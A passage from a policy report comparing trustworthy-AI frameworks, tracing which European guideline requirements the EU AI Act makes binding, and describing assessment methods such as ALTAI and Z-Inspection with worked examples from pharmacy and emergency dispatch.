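Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's website. Removing the references to diversity, equity and inclusion could affect how organisations map context. Under version 1.0, the people who establish the context should be demographically diverse and have broad expertise in the field and in user experience. If NIST deletes this whole item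 and not just its reference to diversity, organisations will have less guidance on who should establish the context.

NIST has also begun to write "profiles", which adapt the general framework to a type of system or a sector. It published one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for critical infrastructure in April 2026.

### The ISO/IEC definition

ISO and IEC develop international standards through committees of national bodies. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) is a vocabulary for information technology in general, separate from the standards that European bodies are writing to support the AI Act. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". An advisory group proposed this wording in 2019 after reviewing how different committees dealt with trustworthiness, according to the two bodies' joint committee on information technology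 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). A broader standard on the concept, ISO/IEC 31303, was still a draft in October 2026.

The vocabulary gives 15 examples of characteristics, including accuracy, safety, privacy, transparency and usability, but not fairness. Usability has no counterpart among the main headings of the other frameworks. It means the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals in a specified context, so nobody can assess it without first saying who the users are.

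Under the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness, an assessor has to find out who the stakeholders are and what they expect before verifying anything. An assessor could go through the seven European requirements without learning what a particular group of users expects. The same translation software could be trustworthy under the ISO/IEC definition for tourists ordering dinner but untrustworthy for a court interpreter.

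I think this definition is the right place to start, but the word "expectations" is ambiguous. It can mean what people predict or what they are entitled to. Employees who have learned that a well-being app passes their data to managers expect it to do so again, but meeting that expectation doesn't make the app trustworthy. The definition only makes sense if it refers to what stakeholders can reasonably demand. Someone then has to judge which demands are reasonable, probably by using rights and principles like those on the European list.

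Stakeholders may also expect different things. The bank's managers want few defaults, a loan officer wants scores they can defend to a customer, and the applicant wants fair consideration. The definition doesn't specify whose expectations come first.

Verifiability means that someone must be able to measure, or demonstrate with objective evidence, that a system meets stakeholders' expectations. Users' satisfaction alone doesn't make a system trustworthy, so trustworthiness is distinct from perceived trustworthiness. The requirement also favours expectations that are easy to measure. A bank can check whether a score arrives within two seconds much more easily than whether the score helps an officer have an honest conversation with someone in debt.

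### The five frameworks side by side

| | European guidelines | OECD | UNESCO | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Independent expert group set up by the European Commission | OECD Council | General Conference of member states | US government agency | International standards bodies |
| Legal status | Voluntary | Not legally binding, but a political commitment | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
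| Addressee | Developers and deployers | Governments and AI actors | Member states first, then all AI actors | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Anyone who works with information technology |
| Principles | 4 principles, 7 requirements | 5 principles | 4 values, 10 principles | 7 characteristics | 1 definition, 15 example characteristics |
| Treatment of context | Explanation depends on the stakes; practitioners weigh conflicts case by case | Several duties apply as "appropriate to the context" | Use of AI must be proportionate; conflicts need a contextual assessment | A separate function, map | Context determines which characteristics apply |
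| Role of users | Practitioners inform, protect and consult them | Those who operate AI can be AI actors | End-users are AI actors | Organisations document their expectations and collect feedback | Their expectations, as stakeholders, are part of the definition |

### Counting the guidelines

For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched systematically for AI guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations. They found 84 documents and coded the text of each for ethical principles. They identified eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. The most common were transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

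Sustainability appeared in only 14 documents, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were poorly represented among those who wrote the guidelines. UNESCO's later text partly addresses both gaps by including sustainability among its principles and calling for attention to low- and middle-income countries.

Jobin and colleagues found weaker agreement on what the principles meant. The guidelines differed on how to interpret a principle, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to implement it.

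Hagendorff (2020) compared 22 major guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a semi-systematic review. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in roughly 80% of them. Hagendorff pointed out that engineers can develop technical solutions to these problems, such as a fairness metric or a method for protecting data. The guidelines contained much less about the political abuse of AI, the lack of diversity among the people who build it, or its hidden use of energy and poorly paid labour, and they rarely covered care or social relationships. If Hagendorff is right, the popular principles are partly those that people can apply to a system on its own, which would help explain why a user's circumstances are easy to miss.

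Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate UNESCO's and NIST's texts and the spread of generative AI. Some newer counts exist, but they are less thorough. *Exploring trustworthy artificial intelligence and its stakeholders* (Hussain, Koutsikouri and Ljungberg, 2025) reports that AlgorithmWatch had collected 167 guidelines when it stopped accepting submissions in April 2024. Another public collection, Linking AI Principles, had 115 a year later. These figures depend on what people submitted and what the curators chose to include, so they can't show how fast the number of guidelines grew.

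Hussain and colleagues also tabulated 14 frameworks, most of which had between four and ten principles. A framework with fewer principles doesn't necessarily require less, since the European one derives seven requirements from four principles.

### Do the same words mean the same thing?

All five frameworks value transparency, but they give different things to an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan because of an AI score.

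Under the European guidelines, the applicant should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to their level of knowledge. Under the OECD principles, the bank should provide plain information about the factors behind the decision "where feasible and useful", and enough information for the applicant to challenge it. UNESCO's Recommendation goes further on procedure, because the applicant should be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision. NIST also advises the bank to set up an appeals process and tailor its explanations to the recipient, but as good risk management. Under the ISO/IEC definition, what the bank has to do depends on what the applicant and the other stakeholders expect. A bank with a complex model might therefore satisfy the OECD principle by arguing that an explanation wasn't feasible, and still fall short of UNESCO's Recommendation.

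The frameworks also treat fairness differently. NIST focuses on managing bias, but it warns that a system with balanced predictions can still be unfair if disabled people can't use it. UNESCO's text also covers whether rich and poor countries share the benefits of AI fairly, which a bank couldn't establish by testing its own model.

*What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an online compilation of definitions, shows that ISO/IEC documents use "autonomy" in three ways. Under one definition, an autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. Under another, it only has to work for long periods without human intervention, so a reliable thermostat would count. The European guidelines use the word for people's autonomy, which AI systems are supposed to respect. *Exploring the landscape of trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of principles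 and tools, warns that policymakers and engineers may use the same term with different meanings without noticing.

#### Mittelstadt's argument

Many AI guidelines, including the European ones, resemble the principles of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks, and sees this as a more fundamental problem than vocabulary.

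Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers usually work for companies and owe no comparable duty to the people their systems affect. Doctors can also learn what good conduct means from their profession's long history, while AI developers come from many backgrounds and share no such tradition. Hospitals have ethics committees and established ways of applying principles to cases, but nobody had shown how to reliably turn a principle such as "fairness" into design decisions for AI. Doctors who behave badly can lose their licence, a penalty that doesn't apply to most AI developers because they are unlicensed.

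Mittelstadt concludes that it is too early to celebrate agreement on principles, because it may hide deep political and ethical disagreement. For example, a company and a trade union can both sign a document in favour of fairness because each expects to interpret fairness in its own way.

Few defenders of principles would disagree with the title, because it includes the word "alone". They reply that a shared list still gives assessors a common starting point. Without one, a company could choose to be assessed only on the qualities its product already has. The list lets an assessor ask about privacy even if the company would prefer to talk about accuracy, and it lets two assessors compare their findings under the same headings.

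*Exploring the landscape of trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that the European Union and the United States drew up a joint draft vocabulary of 65 terms, which describes trustworthy AI in the European terms of lawful, ethical and robust. NIST has also published a crosswalk, which matches each item of its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. A company that has done the work for one can reuse much of it for the other.

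The crosswalk also shows how much detail such matching can lose. One NIST item concerns policies on the risks of using other firms' software and data, including infringement of their rights. Another concerns contingency plans for when that software fails. NIST matches both to the same two ISO/IEC headings, one on allocating responsibilities and one on suppliers. Someone reading only those headings couldn't tell whether a company with excellent supplier contracts also had a plan for an outage.

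*In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (Seger, 2022) concedes that principles are a weak starting point for practical rules. Seger sees their main value in their influence on the culture of AI development. That may be true for developers, but I think principles are a better starting point for assessors than Seger allows, because a list of topics is useful even to people who disagree about what counts as a pass.

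The United Kingdom treats that disagreement as an advantage. It has five general principles, including fairness and transparency, and expects existing regulators to interpret them within their own fields, as THEMIS 5.0's *One Technology, Many Rulebooks, The Fragmentation of Global AI Governance* (2026) describes. Fairness can then mean one thing in banking and another in healthcare, with a public authority answerable for each interpretation. This deals with one of Mittelstadt's worries, since the parties no longer choose the meaning that suits them. But a government would still have to legislate to give anyone a duty towards the people a system affects, or to penalise ignoring them.

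## Which of the requirements are now binding?

The European Union has turned much of its 2019 guidelines into law, but most of the resulting duties don't apply yet. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers four of the seven requirements fairly fully: oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. It covers fairness and accountability in part, and societal and environmental well-being hardly at all. Most of these duties apply only to systems classified as high-risk, and they start in December 2027 at the earliest.

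The guidelines remain voluntary. The Act mentions them in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose without creating duties. *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists all seven requirements and calls them "non-binding ethical principles". Under *Recital 7* (AI Act Service Desk), the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. A company that ignores the guidelines therefore faces a penalty only where an article of the Act, or another law, imposes the same requirement.

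### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act bans a few practices, sets duties for high-risk systems, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most other governments had chosen ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety check, such as a lift or a medical device. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, marking exams, credit scoring, policing and asylum. The Act exempts fraud detection, so the list covers a bank's credit scoring but not its card fraud filter. A developer (a "provider" in the Act) can also avoid the high-risk duties if it concludes that a listed system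 poses no significant risk, but it must document that conclusion and register the system.

| European requirement | Binding for high-risk systems | Voluntary, missing or left to other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design that allows oversight; competent staff with authority to override | Most effects on users' autonomy, apart from banned forms of manipulation |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management; appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Numerical thresholds |
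| Privacy and data governance | Quality criteria for training, validation and test data | Privacy itself, which data protection law covers |
| Transparency | Logs, technical documentation and instructions for deployers; notice and explanation for many affected people | Explanations suited to each recipient's knowledge |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data; accessibility for disabled people | Diverse development teams; stakeholder participation |
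| Societal and environmental well-being | Almost nothing | Environmental sustainability |
| Accountability | Quality management, monitoring after sale, incident reports | Compensation; outside audits for most systems |

Human oversight changed least on its way into law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse an output. Deployers must give the task to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In 2018 the expert group wanted employees to be free to decide against a recommendation, and this is now a duty. It is less clear whether "support" includes enough time. An officer with two minutes per application may have the authority to override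 a score but too little time to assess it.

The rules on robustness are much vaguer. Accuracy must be "appropriate", and the developer must declare it in the instructions for use. For risk management, the developer must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also consider the training it can expect the deployer to have and the "presumable context" of use. Because the context need only be "presumable", a developer can comply by making a reasonable guess about a workplace without visiting it.

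On fairness, developers must examine their data for bias, but the Act doesn't specify how much unequal treatment between groups is too much. Checking for ethnic bias requires data on people's ethnicity, which conflicts with privacy, and the Act does settle that conflict. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act (the "Digital Omnibus on AI"), lets developers and deployers use such data under strict conditions. They may use it only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be good enough. They must also protect it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Before the amendment, only developers of high-risk systems had this permission.

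The EU AI Act leaves much of the rest to voluntary codes of conduct. *Article 95* requires the AI Office and the member states to encourage codes for all AI systems, which can cover environmental sustainability, inclusive design and stakeholder participation. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165* expresses the hope that voluntary use of the high-risk rules for other systems will lead to more ethical and trustworthy AI. Consulting the people a system may affect remains optional. The Act also imposes few legal duties on well-being. For example, developers of general-purpose models must document the models' energy use, but no article limits it.

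The requirement to document trade-offs is now binding in a narrower form. Developers must record in their technical documentation the trade-offs they made when choosing technical solutions to meet the legal requirements. Authorities can ask for this documentation, but a loan applicant or a trade union has no general right to see it.

### What applies, and when

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In the amending regulation, the European Union says it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because keeping the date would have raised costs too much. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the changes on 16 June, with 174 abstentions. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

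| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans; the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; marking of output from older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
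| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The bans that took effect in February 2025 cover some forms of social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and emotion recognition at work or school unless it is for medical or safety reasons. Of the rules now in force, these bans are the closest to the "red lines" that were removed from the guidelines.

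On 2 December 2026, the EU added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and another on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks either ban if it intends the system to produce such material, or if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and the developer has no adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks either ban only by using a system to produce such material. With these bans, lawmakers turned human dignity, which the expert group had exempted from any weighing against benefits, into conditions that an authority can check. The preamble to the amendments justifies the bans partly by dignity.

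Since the same day, developers of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 have had to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for unmarked output, whichever is higher in each case.

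The duty to promote AI literacy among staff, which already applies to nearly every workplace with AI, became weaker in 2026. Developers and deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level. They should still take account of the context in which staff use the system.

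The later dates also leave many existing systems exempt. If a developer lawfully sells the first unit of a credit-scoring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for complying. A private bank could therefore use an old scoring system for years after the rules begin. The exemption spares companies from redoing finished work, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and avoid improvements that would count as significant changes.

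### How standards fill in the law

An engineer can't tell what to build from a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy". The Act leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards. But once the EU's Official Journal lists one, authorities must presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"), and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A developer that doesn't follow the standard must show that its system meets those requirements.

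If a standard set out how to test whether overseers can detect errors, a developer whose credit-scoring software passed the test would have strong evidence of compliance with that part of the oversight rules. The people who wrote the test would therefore decide much of what "effective oversight" means in practice.

The standards are well behind schedule. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only a standard on quality management, which concerns how companies that provide AI systems organise their work. The rest were still in development. The planned standard closest to the guidelines is EN 18229-1, the first part of the "AI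 Trustworthiness Framework", which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, lists it as still under development.

Taking part in the technical committees requires time and expertise that companies can provide more easily than consumer groups or unions. The joint committee has a task group on inclusiveness to counter this. The group reviews the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), in which ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, tries to help more stakeholders take part. A union representative who joins the work can ask how much time staff need, though the answer will have to suit every workplace the standard covers.

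For most high-risk uses in Annex III, developers check their own systems before attaching the CE mark, the label that shows conformity with EU product rules. Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a check by an independent body. The United States has emphasized outside checks more but kept them voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments concern a company's internal controls, so they give no rights to people who use a particular system or are affected by it.

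### What users and affected people can demand

The Act treats loan officers and loan applicants very differently. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. If a bank assigns a loan officer to oversee the system, it must also give the officer training and the power to override it. But the bank doesn't have to ask officers what they need from the system.

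The applicant should learn that the bank uses a high-risk system to help make the decision, and can ask for an explanation if the bank refuses the loan. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* grants this right to people who face a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, here the bank, must give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A score of 412 points alone would hardly meet that standard. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. That reading is sensible, because an explanation that gives no grounds for objecting is of little use to the applicant. But Article 86 doesn't expressly require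 the bank to explain what the applicant could change before applying again.

It is unclear when this right starts. The EU did not postpone Article 86, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start in December 2027. A bank could argue that applicants cannot use the right until then, or that it does not cover older systems that remain unchanged. Meanwhile, applicants may have a similar right under EU data protection law if the decision was made solely by automated means.

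Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, requires authorities to take complaints into account in their surveillance work. The officer, the applicant or a union could all complain, but this doesn't entitle them to a ruling on their own case or to compensation, which depends on other laws. The guidelines include more redress than this.

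#### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The fundamental rights impact assessment is the closest the Act comes to examining a system in its actual setting. It assesses, before a system is first used, how the system could affect people's legal rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private company that screens job applicants with AI doesn't have to do this assessment.

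A bank would first describe the process in which it will use the scores, and how long and how often it will use them. It would then identify the groups of people likely to be affected "in the specific context" and the harms each group might suffer. Self-employed applicants with irregular incomes might be one such group. Finally, it would describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The bank would send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if circumstances change. In similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment, even one by the developer. Since the 2026 amendments, it may also copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment.

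A manager could complete all of this at a desk, because the article does not require the bank to speak to an applicant or a loan officer. A recital does suggest involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, considers stakeholder engagement essential and wants the Commission to consult on the questionnaire that deployers will fill in. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for "active and impactful participation". CECU expected the duty to start in August 2026, but it now starts in December 2027, which leaves time to write participation into the questionnaire.

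Those who want to do more can also consult *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which sets out a method for researchers who seek EU funding and covers participation as a separate topic. The Commission's research department published it in May 2026, but it isn't official EU guidance and creates no obligations. Mantelero wants assessors to consider whether a system fits both the rights of the people affected and the ethical values of the groups present where it will operate. Lawyers can work out much of the fit with rights from legal texts, but somebody has to find out what those groups value.

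Member states may be able to require more than the AI Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies, and that national authorities may impose stricter scrutiny before deployment. They can't add to developers' duties, which are meant to be identical across the EU so that products can move freely. If this reading is correct, a government could require a benefits office to interview claimants before using AI, but it couldn't require the developer to interview them before selling the software.

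### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

The Act's stated purpose includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that the Act treats trustworthiness as the acceptability of risk. On this reading, once a developer has reduced the risks, judged the remainder acceptable and completed the conformity assessment, lawmakers count the system as trustworthy and expect citizens to trust it.

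Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in public institutions and their use of AI, and found that trust is more complicated than this sequence implies. It depends partly on the institution that uses the system and on people's earlier experience with it. They therefore doubt that the EU can produce trust by regulating risk, and warn that people may trust a system more or less than it deserves.

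The two ideas also differ because a risk can be acceptable on average and still be too high for a particular decision. Suppose a credit-scoring system makes few errors overall but often misjudges people with seasonal work. The developer might reasonably accept that risk and warn about it in the instructions. But a loan officer in a seaside town where half the customers have seasonal jobs would be right not to rely on the scores.

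The best reply to this criticism is that a law needs a threshold that authorities can enforce equally against every company. They can require a company to reduce its system's risks to an acceptable level, but they can't require the system to deserve a particular officer's trust for a particular customer. Acceptable risk is also necessary for trustworthiness, since nobody should trust a system whose dangers are unacceptable. The Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a risk and requires developers to keep monitoring their systems after sale. Laux and colleagues based their criticism on the Commission's 2021 proposal, and lawmakers later added the rights impact assessment and the right to an explanation.

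This reply justifies regulating by risk, but not calling the result trustworthy. The additions help the officer in the seaside town only if the bank's assessment identifies the problem with seasonal workers, and the bank can complete that assessment without asking the officer. A more modest label, such as "acceptably safe for its intended purpose", would describe what a developer has shown when it attaches the CE mark. The officer would still decide whether to rely on the system for a particular customer.

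## How is an AI system assessed against the requirements?

An organisation that uses ALTAI, the European expert group's checklist, answers a prepared set of questions about its own system. In Z-Inspection, a process developed by academics, a team of experts first studies one system in its setting, then sorts the problems it has found under the seven requirements.

### ALTAI

More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot of the first list, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. After their feedback, the High-Level Expert Group on AI shortened the list, cut down on vague adjectives and separated legal obligations from recommendations, according to the website of the online version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

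In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment* (2020), the High-Level Expert Group on AI tells organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they work through the list. The AI Act will also require this of some deployers. The group's sample questions for the impact assessment cover discrimination, the rights of children, personal data, and freedom of expression and assembly. Follow-up questions concern the organisation's processes, such as whether it monitors the system for harm to children and can put that harm right.

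The organisation then puts together a team with different expertise, from its own staff or from outside. The experts suggest designers and developers, data scientists, procurement officers, legal staff, managers, and the front-line staff who will work with the system. Their examples don't include anyone the system helps make decisions about, although the experts encourage organisations to involve "all relevant stakeholders".

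ALTAI has one section for each requirement, divided into 19 subsections in all. Many questions come in pairs. The team first considers whether a risk exists, such as the system causing workers to lose skills, and then whether the organisation has done anything about it. Other questions call for a description, such as which forms of human oversight apply or how long the developer will provide security updates. In the online version, some answers let the team skip questions that no longer apply.

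Organisations may leave out questions that don't suit their system and add their own. This flexibility is necessary because no single list could fit both a chatbot and a fraud detector. But it also weakens the protection a shared list is meant to give, because a company that would do badly on energy use can decide that energy use isn't relevant.

### A worked example: relying on the system too much

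Suppose a hospital pharmacy buys a tool that compares each new prescription with the patient's other medicines and marks it "clear" or "check". A pharmacist then decides whether to release the medicine. ALTAI's section on human agency and oversight has a short chain of questions about whether end-users could rely too much on such a tool. The table gives simplified versions of the questions, with two invented sets of answers.

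| Question | Minimal answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system guide decisions that affect people? | Yes. | Yes. The label influences whether a pharmacist opens the patient's record before releasing a medicine. |
| Could end-users rely on it too much? | Possibly. | Yes. In a three-week trial, pharmacists opened the record for 85% of prescriptions without the tool, but for only 40% of those marked "clear". |
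| Are there procedures to prevent this? | Yes, training. | Only in part. The training mentions that the tool misses some interactions, but nobody has tested whether pharmacists still notice them. |

Both sets of answers complete this part of the list, but only the useful ones give the team something to act on. The fall from 85% to 40% doesn't prove over-reliance, since saving pharmacists time was the reason for buying the tool. It becomes a problem if pharmacists now miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

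The team could test this by writing 20 fictitious prescriptions with dangerous combinations, having the tool wrongly mark them all "clear", and mixing them with ordinary ones in a training version of the software. If pharmacists catch 18 of the errors when they can't see the label and 11 when they can, the label is making them less careful, and the hospital has a figure to improve.

The next step is to choose remedies. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* tabulates evidence that a healthcare organisation could produce for each ALTAI requirement. For human oversight, it lists controls for overruling the system, calibrated displays of confidence, rules for referring difficult cases, and training materials. A display is calibrated if the tool is right about nine times in ten when it shows 90% confidence. The hospital might also hide the label for high-risk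 medicines until the pharmacist has recorded a decision. It would then repeat the test and keep both results with its answers.

Other parts of ALTAI bear on the same problem. One question under accuracy is whether the organisation tells end-users what level of accuracy to expect. According to a footnote, users' confidence will depend on how well their expectations match the system's actual performance, which is close to the idea of calibrated trust. The section on well-being includes questions about the loss of skills. A pharmacist who rarely checks drug interactions may be unable to do so when the tool is down.

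If the hospital did none of this, it could still finish the assessment and start using the tool. ALTAI has no pass mark, and the hospital's managers decide what to do about a bad answer.

### Scores, recommendations and the disclaimer

The vice-chair of the expert group and a team at University College Cork built the online version as a prototype, according to a presentation by Zicari (2024), who leads the Z-Inspection initiative. After users answer the questions, the tool produces a score for each requirement and a list of recommendations. It plots the scores on a polar diagram, with seven axes running out from the centre, where a weak area looks like a dent.

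*Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes how a team with business and technical backgrounds used the tool to assess an industrial system that included a voice assistant. The system scored highest on privacy and data governance. It scored lower on human agency and on societal well-being, but the tool produced no recommendations for improving either.

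The scores are also based on the team's own answers about its system, which nobody checks. A pharmacy that wrongly reported good training would therefore get a better result than one that admitted a gap. In a disclaimer, the expert group's members say that they "do not offer any guarantee" that a system assessed with ALTAI complies with the seven requirements, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on the results.

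### Z-Inspection

The Z-Inspection initiative began when a few computer scientists tried to assess a real AI system against the European guidelines, as Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) recount in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*. They could examine the software, but they didn't know enough about ethics or the field where people would use the system to recognise every problem, so they brought in people who did and developed a process for working together. The initiative now has more than 100 experts in 40 countries, according to Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, an article on a European Commission portal.

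Vetter and colleagues develop and use the process. They see ALTAI as a good starting point but too general. For example, many of its robustness questions concern cyberattacks, but the systems they assessed ran on devices with no internet connection.

#### Set up

In the set-up phase, the participants agree on the terms and establish who asked for the inspection and why, whether the results will be public, and which stakeholders are missing. They also look for conflicts of interest. If an outside company built the system, it doesn't join the team. Sometimes the organisation that uses the system passes on all questions to that company so that the assessors never deal with the company directly.

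The team works best with 10 to 20 experts, in the experience of Vetter and colleagues. They give an example with 15 members:

- a team lead and a rapporteur, who keeps the minutes
- two "use-case owners", who are responsible for the system in their organisation
- three experts in the field, such as radiologists
- three technical experts
- two ethicists and two lawyers
- one representative of end-users

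Vetter and colleagues also list representatives of affected people, such as patients, among the roles a team should fill, but this example includes none. They write that more experimentation is needed on how to involve the people a system affects.

The team then sets the boundaries of the assessment. For the pharmacy tool, the team would have to decide whether to look only at the pharmacists' work or also at that of the doctors who write the prescriptions. Doctors might take less care once they know that software checks their work, and the team would miss this if it looked only at the pharmacists.

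#### Assess

The assessors first work out how people use the system, or will use it. In a series of workshops, the owners present the system and answer questions, and the assessors write "socio-technical scenarios". A scenario covers the system's aim, the people involved and what they expect, the steps of the work, and the technology.

Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control how a system's effects on people were described, so they want owners to make precise claims that the team can check. Their method separates claims, arguments and evidence. The pharmacy's supplier might claim that its tool catches dangerous combinations of medicines. The evidence might be a test on last year's prescriptions, and the argument would explain why last year's prescriptions are a fair guide to next year's. In Zicari's presentation, a claim without evidence counts as an assumption, and the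 team records it as a possible risk.

The experts first describe each issue in their own words. They usually do this in separate groups for fields such as medicine, law and technology, so that one confident speaker doesn't steer everyone. They then map the issues to the European framework. In an assessment of software that scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients, one issue was that a doctor could hardly trace a score back to the X-ray image. The experts mapped it to three requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, and transparency.

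The mapping helps people from different professions see why a technical fault might be an ethical problem, but it is not a measurement. In the COVID-19 case, more than 40 experts identified over 50 issues, and different groups assigned similar issues to very different requirements. The team wrote a language-processing tool to find similar descriptions, and representatives of the groups then agreed on a final list. A hospital can fix a fault whichever requirement it is listed under, but comparing two systems by counting their issues under "fairness" would be a mistake.

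#### Resolve

Some issues involve a conflict between two values, which the team calls a tension, and the recommendation depends on the kind of conflict. In a true dilemma, the owners can't fully serve both values, so the team advises them to be open about the trade-off they have chosen. A dilemma in practice results from current limits on technology, time or money, and the owners may be able to reduce it by collecting more data or testing further. In a false dilemma, another option serves both values, and the team recommends it.

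The team gives its recommendations to the owners, who are free to ignore them. Where necessary, the process continues with "ethical maintenance", which means checking the system again as its data, software or surroundings change.

### Recognising cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), one of the fullest published examples of an assessment, concerns emergency calls in Copenhagen. When someone's heart stops, their chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to press on the patient's chest until the ambulance arrives. Dispatchers in Copenhagen were missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. These arrests make up only about 1% of calls, and each dispatcher handles 10 to 20 a year.

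A team led by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg of the city's emergency medical services worked with a start-up on a system to help dispatchers. Software turns the call into text, and a second model looks for patterns in the questions and answers. If the caller says the patient is unconscious and has blue lips, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher can act on the alert or ignore it. The service began using the system in autumn 2020.

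The developers made two choices that mattered later. They had the model ignore background noise, because passing buses and scraping chairs sounded like a dying patient's gasps and caused false alarms. They also accepted more false alarms in order to catch more real cases, because they considered a missed cardiac arrest much worse than an unnecessary alert.

#### The evidence

The assessment ran from September 2020 to March 2021, and about 30 people took part in the assess phase. They had two studies to work with, both by Blomberg's team.

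The first study applied the model to 108,607 recorded calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. The model was faster than the dispatchers, with a median of 44 seconds against 54, and caught a larger share of the real cases. But only 21% of its alerts were correct, compared with 33% for the dispatchers.

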